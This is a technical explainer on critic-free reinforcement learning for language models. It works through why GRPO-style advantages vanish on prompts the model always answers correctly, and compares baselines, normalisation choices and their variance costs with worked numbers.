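# Why critic-free reinforcement learning learns nothing from prompts the model always answers correctly, and what can be done about it

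## How a language model is trained on checkable answers without a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and, usually, to imitate worked solutions. At first the score came from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the later shift to scoring with a deterministic program, which can replace the second network when a question has a known answer. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

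The most widely used methods have the model answer the same question several times and then compare the answers. They are called "critic-free" because they don't use a critic, an extra network that older methods train to predict how well the model will do. The model learns from differences in correctness between its answers, so it learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

A prompt is a training question whose answer a program can check. A rollout is one sampled response to a prompt, including the reasoning before the final answer. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over rollouts. The verifier is the program that gives a rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

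Verifiers are mostly simple. They usually compare final answers or symbolic forms in mathematics, run tests on code, or apply a parser to structured output (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). In the standard setup, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalise in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the reward depends only on the final answer. A rollout that makes algebra mistakes but reaches the right answer still gets a reward of 1. Wen and colleagues prove that training still favours sound reasoning, on average, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Their proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

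### One training step

Most people now use a procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts. A typical recent run, in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), used 120 at a time.
2. The current policy generates G rollouts for each prompt. These form the prompt's group, and G is the group size. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. DeepSeek used G = 64; the default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, is 8. With 120 prompts and 8 rollouts each, a step produces 960 rollouts.
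3. The verifier marks every rollout 1 or 0.
4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus some reference value (the baseline), often rescaled.
5. The optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The next step then starts from the changed policy, with new prompts and new rollouts.

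Generating rollouts can take most of the compute. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and they estimate that generation took about 80% of the GPU-hours. The policy has to write a rollout before the verifier can mark it, so generation uses compute even when the rollout turns out to be of no use in step 5.

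### The policy gradient and the baseline

A rollout is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. Adding up the logarithms of those probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole rollout. The gradient of that number with respect to the model's parameters is a direction: move the parameters a little that way and the rollout becomes more likely. The policy gradient averages these directions over the group, weighting each by its rollout's advantage:

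g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th rollout, πθ is the policy with parameters θ, and Aᵢ is the advantage. The sign of Aᵢ determines whether the update raises or lowers the rollout's probability, and its size determines how strongly. The rest of each method in this family specifies how to compute Aᵢ and how far the parameters may move in one update.

Using the raw reward as the weight, without a baseline, gives correct rollouts weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0. The resulting update is right on average but noisy. Every correct rollout gets full weight, even on a prompt the policy usually solves, and the direction of the total update depends heavily on which rollouts were sampled.

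Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. A baseline b gives every rollout the same weight, so it contributes b times the gradient of the sum of all rollout probabilities to the expected gradient. That sum is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that b may depend on the prompt but not on the rollout it weights.

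If the current policy answers a prompt correctly three times in four, its success rate is p = 0.75, and the average squared weight with raw rewards is also 0.75. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75 changes the weights to +0.25 for a correct rollout and −0.75 for a wrong one, which cuts the average squared weight by three quarters, to about 0.19. The variance of the gradient tends to fall with it. The update also now lowers the probability of wrong rollouts, which had zero weight under raw rewards.

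### What a critic does, and what it costs

A natural baseline for a prompt is the policy's expected reward on it. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is p, the probability of a correct answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was developed at OpenAI on simulated robots and Atari games. Because p isn't known in advance, PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate it.

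In a language model, the critic reads the prompt and the rollout so far, and predicts the final reward at every token rather than once per prompt. When the reward is 0 or 1 and arrives only at the end, the ideal prediction is the probability that the rollout will end correct. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. So in a rollout that ends correct, a token where the critic gave a 30% chance of success has an advantage of +0.7, and a later token where it gave 90% has an advantage of only +0.1. Other settings also use the critic's later predictions, which reduces the noise further but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.

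The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to learn to predict outcomes during the run. After each batch, the training program compares the critic's predictions with the actual outcomes and reduces the squared error, using a separate loss and optimiser.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a PPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model. The median step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generation and 160 for the policy update. Updating the critic took 151 seconds and computing its predictions took another 38, so the critic accounted for about a third of the step. For memory, the paper counts 16 bytes per parameter to hold a network's weights, gradients and optimiser running averages in ordinary mixed-precision training. At that rate, the policy needs 64 GB and a critic of the same size needs another 64 GB, before any working memory.

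*What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving from dropping the critic at close to half of a run's memory, which fits this accounting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* claims that compute also roughly halves. That saving seems too large given the measured step, because generation takes as long without a critic as with one.

*DeepSeekMath* also argues that, because the reward lands on the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before it. In the run that Li and colleagues measured, the critic learned slowly. They tracked explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess at the average. Their critic started at −32, far worse than that constant guess, and needed 800 training steps to reach about 0.55.

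### The group's mean in place of the critic

GRPO estimates the expected reward by counting. If the policy has just produced G rollouts for a prompt, the share of them that are correct is already an estimate of p, and no second network has to learn it. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group. Other prompts in the batch play no part in it. The group's mean does include the rollout's own reward, which strictly breaks the condition on baselines above, but Bay and Yearick show that for the subtraction this only shrinks the result by a factor of (G − 1)/G, and the learning rate can absorb that. The division by the standard deviation is more contentious, and some variants leave it out.

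Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a wrong step in a correct solution as much as the step that corrected it, which is a drawback compared with PPO.

The objective also includes a limit taken from PPO and, optionally, a KL penalty. The limit applies to the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once this ratio has moved more than a set margin (commonly 20%) from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

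How much the clipping and the KL penalty matter depends on the settings. By default, Hugging Face's implementation makes one update per batch of rollouts. The clipping then has no effect, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.04 in DeepSeek's original run. Hugging Face now sets it to zero by default and describes leaving it out as common practice, though some recent work keeps it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), for example, lists a coefficient of 0.1. When the penalty is on, it affects the update regardless of the rewards.

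DeepSeek's first GRPO run scored rollouts with a learned reward model rather than a verifier, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO with automatic checking became famous a year later with DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely stopped using critics after that.

Dropping the critic may have been premature, at least for small runs. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO at matched batch sizes, measured in rollouts per update. On the terminal tasks, both versions of PPO beat GRPO at batches of 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 percentage points. At 2,048, all of them finished within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting, but the mathematics results, from three runs per setting,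 show the same pattern, with PPO ahead at the smallest batches and GRPO level or better at the largest. Li and colleagues also dispute the critic's reputation for instability. In their experiments, the instability mostly went away once they kept each policy update small. So the case for GRPO is mainly that it is simpler and uses less compute at the batch sizes large runs already use.

### Six correct answers out of eight

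Suppose G = 8 and the verifier marks six rollouts correct and two wrong. This is a mixed group, one that contains both kinds. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard deviation of eight rewards of which six are 1 and two are 0 is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.433. Dividing gives the advantages:

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
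| Two wrong | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

(Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gets +0.54 and −1.62.)

The update therefore raises the probability of each correct rollout with a weight of 0.58 and lowers that of each wrong one with a weight of 1.73, three times as large. The advantages sum to zero, since six times 0.58 and two times 1.73 both come to about 3.46. Subtracting the mean guarantees this for any mixed group. The update moves the policy toward whatever the six correct rollouts have in common and away from whatever the two wrong ones did.

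If k of G rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). If the policy improves and gets seven of the eight right, the advantage of each correct rollout drops to +0.38. The one wrong rollout has an advantage of −2.65, which equals the other seven combined in magnitude.

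## Why the update is zero when every answer is correct

Suppose the policy gets the eighth rollout right as well. All eight rewards are now 1, so their mean is 1 and each reward minus the mean is 0. GRPO rescales these differences to get the advantages, so every advantage is also 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update for that prompt.

The standard deviation of eight equal rewards is also 0, so the rescaling formula gives 0/0. Training software avoids this in one of two ways. Some programs set the advantages to zero whenever the standard deviation is zero, a convention that *ExTra* (2026) describes as standard. Others add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantages zero because the numerator is zero. The constant is 10⁻⁶ in the training code for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and 10⁻⁴ in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang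 and colleagues, 2026).

Changing the reward values doesn't help either. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, but when all the scores in a group are the same, each still equals the group's mean. A larger group doesn't help if all its rollouts are correct.

Taking several updates on the same rollouts doesn't change this either. GRPO's clipped objective multiplies each probability ratio by an advantage. When the advantage is 0, the product is 0 for any parameters, with or without clipping. *ExTra* proves that the reward-driven part of the objective is therefore flat everywhere, not just at the current policy.

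Eight wrong rollouts also give eight zero advantages, and the term "unanimous group" covers both the all-correct and all-wrong cases. Whether training loses anything on average depends on what another baseline would have done with the same rollouts, so a zero from one sampled group doesn't by itself show a loss.

### From seven correct to eight

The two advantage formulas for a mixed group follow from counting. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the mean reward is k/G. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, so the standard deviation is

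σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

A correct rollout's reward is (G − k)/G above the mean, and a wrong rollout's reward is k/G below it. Dividing both by σ gives the advantages quoted earlier, √((G − k)/k) for a correct rollout and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, get the same two expressions from rewards of +1 and −1, because doubling the gap between the rewards also doubles the standard deviation. They point out that the advantages depend only on the two counts, not on the reasoning in a rollout or how confident the policy was.

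For G = 8:

| Correct rollouts (k) | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The signal vanishes abruptly when the last wrong rollout becomes correct, even though the advantage of a correct rollout shrinks steadily down the table. With seven correct, the one wrong rollout has the largest advantage in the table in magnitude. At k = 8, no wrong rollout remains and every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the sum of the squared advantages at G whenever the rewards differ, so the sum is 8 in each of the first four rows and 0 in the last.

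### The group-standard-deviation identity

Grouping the correct and wrong rollouts separately gives a simpler expression for the whole update. Write s̄₊ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts, and s̄₋ for the same average over the wrong ones. The k correct rollouts together contribute k × √((G − k)/k) × s̄₊, which is √(k(G − k)) × s̄₊. The wrong ones contribute the same factor times s̄₋, with a minus sign. Dividing the total by G gives

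g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick prove this and call it the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference in brackets points away from what the wrong rollouts have in common and toward what the correct ones have in common. The standard deviation sets how far the update goes in that direction. It is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. The identity is exact for any group size and any number of parameters, as long as each reward is either 0 or 1 and the policy being updated is the one that generated the rollouts. It does not cover clipping or the KL penalty.

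*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor another way, by bounding the squared length of the GRPO gradient by the product of σ² = k(G − k)/G² and the squared difference between the two average gradients.

Bay and Yearick also describe σ as the size of the update, which is only loosely true for a language model. It is exactly true in their simulated training run, where each prompt has a single parameter and the difference in brackets always equals 1. In a real network, the length of that difference can vary. With seven correct rollouts and one wrong, s̄₋ is the gradient of a single rollout, so it is noisier than an average of four. If the gradients of individual rollouts all vary by about the same amount, the random part of the update is equally large in every mixed group, because the squared advantages always have the same sum. The systematic part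 still shrinks with σ, so the update from a 7–1 group has about two thirds of the signal of one from a 4–4 group and the same amount of noise.

The identity makes it easy to compare GRPO with two of its best-known variants.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its update is therefore σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋). (It also removes GRPO's division by the length of each rollout.) For G = 8, σ² falls from 0.25 when four answers are correct to 0.11 when seven are. A group with seven correct answers thus counts 44% as much as an evenly split group under Dr. GRPO, compared with 66% under GRPO. Liu and colleagues object to the extra weight GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts, which they call a question-level difficulty bias.

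DAPO keeps GRPO's multiplier σ for mixed groups. It removes groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong from the batch and samples more prompts until the batch is full again.

GRPO's multiplier is largest when a group splits evenly between right and wrong answers, but it falls off more slowly than Dr. GRPO's as the split becomes uneven. *What Broke & Why* overstates this difficulty bias when it describes the formula as strongest on prompts that are almost decided and very weak on contested ones. That description fits the lone wrong rollout, whose advantage of −2.65 is large, but not the group as a whole. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts with groups of eight, 17.0% of GRPO's total gradient went to prompts with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. The gap widens with the group size.

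GRPO and Dr. GRPO both produce a zero update for an all-correct group, because σ and σ² are both zero. DAPO doesn't get a signal from the group either, and replaces it with another one.

### What still acts on an all-correct group

The policy's behaviour on a solved prompt can still change, because updates from other prompts change the shared parameters. Some parts of the training objective also act directly on the all-correct group.

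The KL penalty can still change the policy when every answer is correct, because the usual implementation doesn't multiply it by the advantage. On a prompt that the policy learned to solve during training, the reference model may well be worse, so the pull back toward it could slowly undo some of the progress. If wrong rollouts then reappear, the group has mixed rewards again and the reward signal returns. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a growing share of steps late in training as guided by the KL term alone.

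An entropy bonus works in a similar way. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and some training methods include the bonus to keep rollouts varied. On an all-correct group, the bonus still pushes the policy toward more varied tokens, with no reward signal to balance it.

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove zero-advantage groups from the batch because these groups add nothing to the reward part of the loss but still contribute to the KL and entropy parts. This raises the relative weight of the KL and entropy parts, which they warn may make training less stable. If 40% of the rollouts in a batch have zero advantage, the reward part shrinks to 60% of what it would be with only mixed groups. The KL part stays about the same, so its relative weight rises by two thirds even though its coefficient hasn't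 changed.

Zero-advantage rollouts shrink the batch gradient because it is a mean, and they add nothing to the sum but still count in the number that divides it. Zhai and Wang (2026) call this dilution in *Selective Rollout* and measured it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with and without a rule that stops a group early when its rollouts look too similar. The rule cut the share of zero-advantage rollouts from about 40% to about 28%. This raised the share that contributed to the gradient from about 60% to about 72%, which should make the gradient 1.20 times as long. Over four pairs of runs, the measured ratio averaged 1.16.

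The amount of dilution depends on what the software averages over. If it weights every rollout equally, the share of rollouts with zero advantage determines the dilution. If it averages over all tokens in the batch, long rollouts from all-correct groups dilute the gradient more than short ones.

Leaving these rollouts out of the average removes the dilution without generating new ones. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) excludes them with a mask, and He et al. count only the tokens in the groups they keep.

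Masking can't restore the information that more mixed groups would have provided. *DAPO* lists two harms from all-correct groups, a smaller batch gradient and a noisier one, and masking addresses only the first. If 72 of 120 groups are mixed, the noise relative to the gradient's size is the same as in a batch of 72 mixed groups, or about 1.3 times what it would be if all 120 were mixed.

Masking also has the drawback of giving each mixed group more weight when the batch contains fewer of them, so a batch with little information produces an update as large as any other. An ordinary mean gives a mixed group the same weight whether the batch contains 30 other mixed groups or 90.

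### How far Adam offsets the shrinkage

Most of these runs use the optimiser Adam, or its variant AdamW, which largely cancels a constant change in the scale of the gradient. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v. As *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) sets out, both averages get a correction for starting at zero, and the parameter then moves by

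learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant. If dilution multiplies every gradient by 0.6, then m and √v both shrink to 0.6 of their former values and the ratio stays the same, apart from ε.

This weakens part of Zhai and Wang's explanation. Success on unseen tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher in the runs with early stopping, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. They attribute the difference to parameter updates about 16% larger. But they measured the gradient, not the updates, and they trained with AdamW, which should cancel most of a steady 16% increase in the gradient. They also suggest that raising the learning rate by 16% would roughly reproduce the effect, but the two changes aren't equivalent under AdamW, because a higher learning rate does enlarge the updates.

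Adam's correction is incomplete because it responds to the average level of dilution, not to changes from one step to the next. At common settings, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps and m over the last ten. In Zhai and Wang's runs, the zero-advantage share varied between 25% and 70% from step to step, so the contributing share varied by a factor of 2.5. Adam mostly preserves such differences in the size of its updates. If the zero-advantage share climbs during a run, the updates are too small until v catches up.

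When gradients are so small that √v is much smaller than the constant ε, the denominator is effectively constant, and the parameter update shrinks by the same factor as the gradient. This can happen in large-model training, where individual gradient entries can be below 10⁻¹⁴ and ε is commonly 10⁻⁸.

Adam also doesn't correct the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because it rescales their combined gradient. It can make the problem worse. If nearly all groups are unanimous for long enough, v shrinks to match the small KL gradient that remains, and Adam scales that gradient up into normal-sized updates.

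### When a tiny difference counts as a wrong answer

The update is zero because the rewards are exactly equal. Many training recipes add a small term to the correctness reward, such as a length penalty or a formatting bonus, which can give correct answers different rewards and make the update nonzero.

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but one is slightly too long and gets a reward of 0.99 while the other seven get 1.00. The mean is 0.99875, so the seven are 0.00125 above it and the long one is 0.00875 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0033, gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. A group with seven correct answers and one wrong one would have the same advantages, so the update pushes down the long correct answer as hard as it would push down a wrong one.

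This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. A penalty of 0.5 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 0.01. The small constant in the denominator helps only when the differences are about as small as the constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the long rollout's advantage is still −2.57. As Wang and colleagues note, PPO-style clipping doesn't help much either, because it limits the probability ratio, not the advantage.

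The same penalty has little effect in a mixed group. With six rollouts at 1.00, one at 0.99 and one wrong at 0, the long correct answer has an advantage of +0.35 and the other correct ones have +0.38. This gap of 0.03 compares with 3.02 in the all-correct group, so the penalty's effect is about a hundred times stronger on prompts the policy has already solved.

Larger penalties can cause problems in mixed groups too. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, longer correct answers may have negative advantages. When the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a correct answer's advantage is negative if its penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than the share of wrong answers, here 1/16. In an all-correct group that share is zero, so any above-average penalty makes the advantage negative.

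A format reward also cancels when the software subtracts the group mean if it is the same for every rollout, but it can change the advantages if it differs between rollouts (*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, 2026). A KL penalty can also create small differences if the software subtracts it from the reward instead of keeping it as a separate term. *ARES* (2025) argues against this because it brings a signal unrelated to the task into the comparison within the group. In an all-correct group, the rollouts would differ only in that signal.

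Li, Jiang and colleagues encountered the amplification while training models to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads. One version of their reward was the fraction of a thread's responders who had named a recommended title. If only one list in a group scored above zero, it earned the same advantage whether one of 40 responders had named its title or all 40 had. They prove that, with eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling factor varies between mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51, the ratio of 0.50 to 0.33 in the table above. With fractional rewards from n responders, the scaling can amplify a single vote n-fold.

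One of their runs with the fractional reward failed after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model with an added control on list length trained normally on the same kind of reward, so they describe the n-fold amplification as a worst case.

Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by omitting the division, so the long rollout's advantage would be −0.00875, in proportion to its penalty. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch also usually works, since a few mixed groups are enough to keep that standard deviation from becoming tiny.

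Filtering out unanimous groups also requires choosing whether to test correctness or total reward. DAPO adds a length penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, so a rollout that runs 41 tokens into that range loses 0.01. Its filter counts correct answers, so it discards an all-correct group regardless of the rollouts' lengths. A filter that tested for any variation in total reward would keep a group whose rewards differed only by that 0.01, and the model would train on the difference.

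## What other baselines would do with the same answers

Suppose the policy has a success rate of p = 0.9 on a prompt, and all eight rollouts in a group are correct. This is an ordinary result for such a prompt, with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of 0, but most other baselines would give a positive number:

| Baseline | Value subtracted | Advantage of each correct rollout |
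|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 |
| Batch-wide mean | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Stored success rate from earlier visits | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Critic | 0.9 at the first token, then rising | +0.1, then shrinking |
| Group mean | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 1 | 0 |

The leave-one-out mean is the average reward of the other seven rollouts in the group. The batch-wide mean is 0.6 if the policy gets 60% of the batch right.

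The positive advantages in the table add nothing to the average update, because the baselines that produce them get correspondingly less from mixed groups. For all-correct groups, it is therefore misleading to conclude from the table that GRPO is wasteful, or to say that unanimous groups "erase learning signals", as Xu and Ding (2025) do in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*.

### Mixed groups already carry the whole expected gradient

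Training aims to raise p, so the ideal update for a prompt follows ∇p, the gradient of its success rate. The policy samples the eight rollouts independently, so each rollout's leave-one-out mean doesn't depend on that rollout, and subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible groups is ∇p. Using the group mean instead multiplies the estimate by the factor of (G − 1)/G mentioned earlier.

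When the baseline is the leave-one-out mean, all-correct and all-wrong groups both contribute zero, so the mixed groups supply all of ∇p. Another baseline would have no missing part of ∇p to recover.

Other baselines reach the same total with a different split. The correct rollouts together have probability p, so the gradients of their log-probabilities average ∇p/p. An all-correct group occurs with probability p^G, and a constant baseline b gives each of its rollouts a weight of 1 − b. The all-correct groups therefore contribute

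p^G × (1 − b) × ∇p/p = (1 − b) p^(G−1) ∇p

to the expected update. With p = 0.9 and G = 8, p^(G−1) is 0.478, which gives these shares:

| Baseline | Share of ∇p from all-correct groups | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.90 |
| Batch-wide mean of 0.6 | 19% | 0.18 |
| Stored value of 0.9 | 5% | 0.09 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0% | 0.10 |

The last column averages over all rollouts, correct and wrong. It is a rough guide to noise if correct and wrong rollouts have gradients of about the same length. On that assumption, training without a baseline needs about nine times as many rollouts as training with the leave-one-out mean for the same precision, even though it gets half of its gradient from all-correct groups.

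*Cord* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, considers the case where every possible output earns the same reward. Without a baseline, the expected gradient is zero but the sampled gradient isn't, so every update is noise. Using the leave-one-out mean as the baseline removes that noise completely. A prompt the model always answers correctly (p = 1) is such a case. Adding an artificial reward of 0 to its group would make the advantages positive, which would only bring the noise back.

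A critic's prediction changes from token to token, so advantages can differ within a rollout even when every reward in the group is 1. If the policy makes a mistake that lowers the prediction to 0.4 and then corrects the mistake, the token right after the mistake gets an advantage of +0.6, while a token near the end, where the prediction is 0.99, gets +0.01. In the simplest setting, however, the expected update is still ∇p, so an accurate critic reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average.

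### The gradient fades near p = 1 under any baseline

Write s₊ for the expected log-probability gradient of a correct rollout and s₋ for that of a wrong one. As above, s₊ = ∇p/p. The same argument applied to wrong rollouts, which have a total probability of 1 − p, gives s₋ = −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

s₊ − s₋ = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p) (s₊ − s₋).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The formula doesn't include a baseline, so no unbiased baseline can keep this factor from shrinking as p approaches 1.

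*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds the same factor in the variance of the advantages, but notes that the size of the gradient also depends on the rollouts themselves. The difference s₊ − s₋ could grow as wrong answers become rarer, but if the gradients of wrong rollouts have a maximum length, that growth is limited. ∇p also equals −(1 − p) s₋, so it then has to shrink at least in proportion to the failure rate.

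GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which slows the fading but doesn't stop it. Bay and Yearick note that for large groups the factor becomes √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at the same three success rates.

The problem is older than GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; ICLR 2024) proves a version of it for any bounded reward. The length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the prompt's reward. The constant depends on the output length and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each iteration, even when its baseline is the exact expected reward, so dropping the critic can't be the cause.

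Razin and colleagues focused mainly on prompts on which nearly all outputs score equally badly. Three of the seven datasets in their text-generation benchmark contained many such prompts, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the reward on them. Higher learning rates, a temperature setting and an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training did help, in some datasets with as few as 1% of the prompts. A solved prompt, by contrast, has a small gradient because little reward is left to gain. At p = 0.99, the average reward can rise by only 0.01.

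### Compute, precision and unmeasured quality

The main loss from an all-correct group is compute. At p = 0.99, 92% of groups of eight are all-correct, and the policy has to generate all eight rollouts each time. Changing the baseline doesn't reduce this compute. A run would get a far larger expected gradient by using the same rollouts on a prompt with p = 0.5.

Eight correct answers are still useful as evidence that p is high. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) uses unanimous groups to update a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. It also proves that removing these groups after generation changes only the scale of GRPO's expected update.

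The loss of statistical precision is much smaller. With G = 8, the leave-one-out mean is a noisy estimate of p because it averages only seven rewards. It gives an average squared advantage of p(1 − p) × G/(G − 1), compared with p(1 − p) for a baseline exactly equal to p. Knowing p exactly would therefore help about as much as 14% more rollouts.

Xu and Ding's estimate is much larger. On a prompt with p = 0.9, they estimate that GRPO's gradient has about 1.97 times the variance of theirs. Most of this comes from a factor that increases the variance as if unanimous groups were missing data. But the average already includes the zero gradients from those groups, and the larger gradients from mixed groups make up for them. When the noise is compared with the size of the expected gradient, again assuming gradients of similar length, the ratio is 1.14 for the leave-one-out mean and 1.17 for GRPO.

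With a stored value of 0.9, a careful derivation and a lucky guess that both reach the correct answer get the same advantage of +0.1, so training reinforces them equally. No baseline for this reward can teach the model to prefer clearer or shorter correct answers, because the reward scores all correct answers the same.

### REINFORCE++: a batch-wide mean

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If 60% of the rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the standard deviation is 0.49, so every correct rollout gets +0.82 and every wrong one gets −1.22, regardless of the prompt. An all-correct group therefore still produces an update. The batch statistics include each rollout's own reward, which introduces some bias, but this shrinks as the batch grows and should be very small at the 1,024 or more rollouts the paper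 describes as typical.

The larger problem is variance, because a single baseline can't suit both easy and hard prompts. Before the division, a baseline of 0.6 makes the average squared advantage twice as large as the correct baseline does at p = 0.9, and 16 times as large at p = 0.99. Nearly solved prompts therefore add a lot of noise and almost no expected gradient.

The results mostly favor REINFORCE++ over GRPO. In a test of overfitting, Hu and colleagues trained on just 30 questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 edition. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training questions and 0% on the new ones, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per question, GRPO scored 0.4% on the new questions and REINFORCE++ scored 40.0%. In a more typical run on the MATH dataset, REINFORCE++ was ahead by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AMC 2023, but behind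 by 1 point on MATH-500. The two methods differ in both baseline and scaling, so these results don't show that the updates from all-correct groups helped.

Results from a second version of the method suggest that the scaling matters more. This version subtracts the group mean before normalising over the batch, so all-correct groups again get zero advantage. Hu and colleagues recommend it for complex reasoning and tool use, partly because subtracting the group mean filters out uninformative rollouts. On five sets of competition problems, with a Python tool available, it averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

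### Single-stream policy optimisation: a stored value for each prompt

Xu and Ding's single-stream policy optimisation samples one rollout per prompt instead of a group, and subtracts a stored estimate of the prompt's success rate from the reward. It keeps running counts of each prompt's correct and wrong answers, and the estimate is the fraction that are correct. Before adding a new result, it multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor between 0.875 and 0.96, which gives the estimate a memory of roughly 8 to 25 answers. The factor is lower if the policy has changed a lot, as measured by KL divergence, since it last answered the prompt.

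The advantage uses the estimate from before the new result, so the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout and the gradient stays unbiased. The program then normalises the advantages over the batch, which introduces the same small bias as in REINFORCE++. A stale estimate increases the variance. If the stored value is still 0.6 when the true success rate has risen to 0.9, the average squared advantage is 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the method temporarily does no better than a batch-wide mean.

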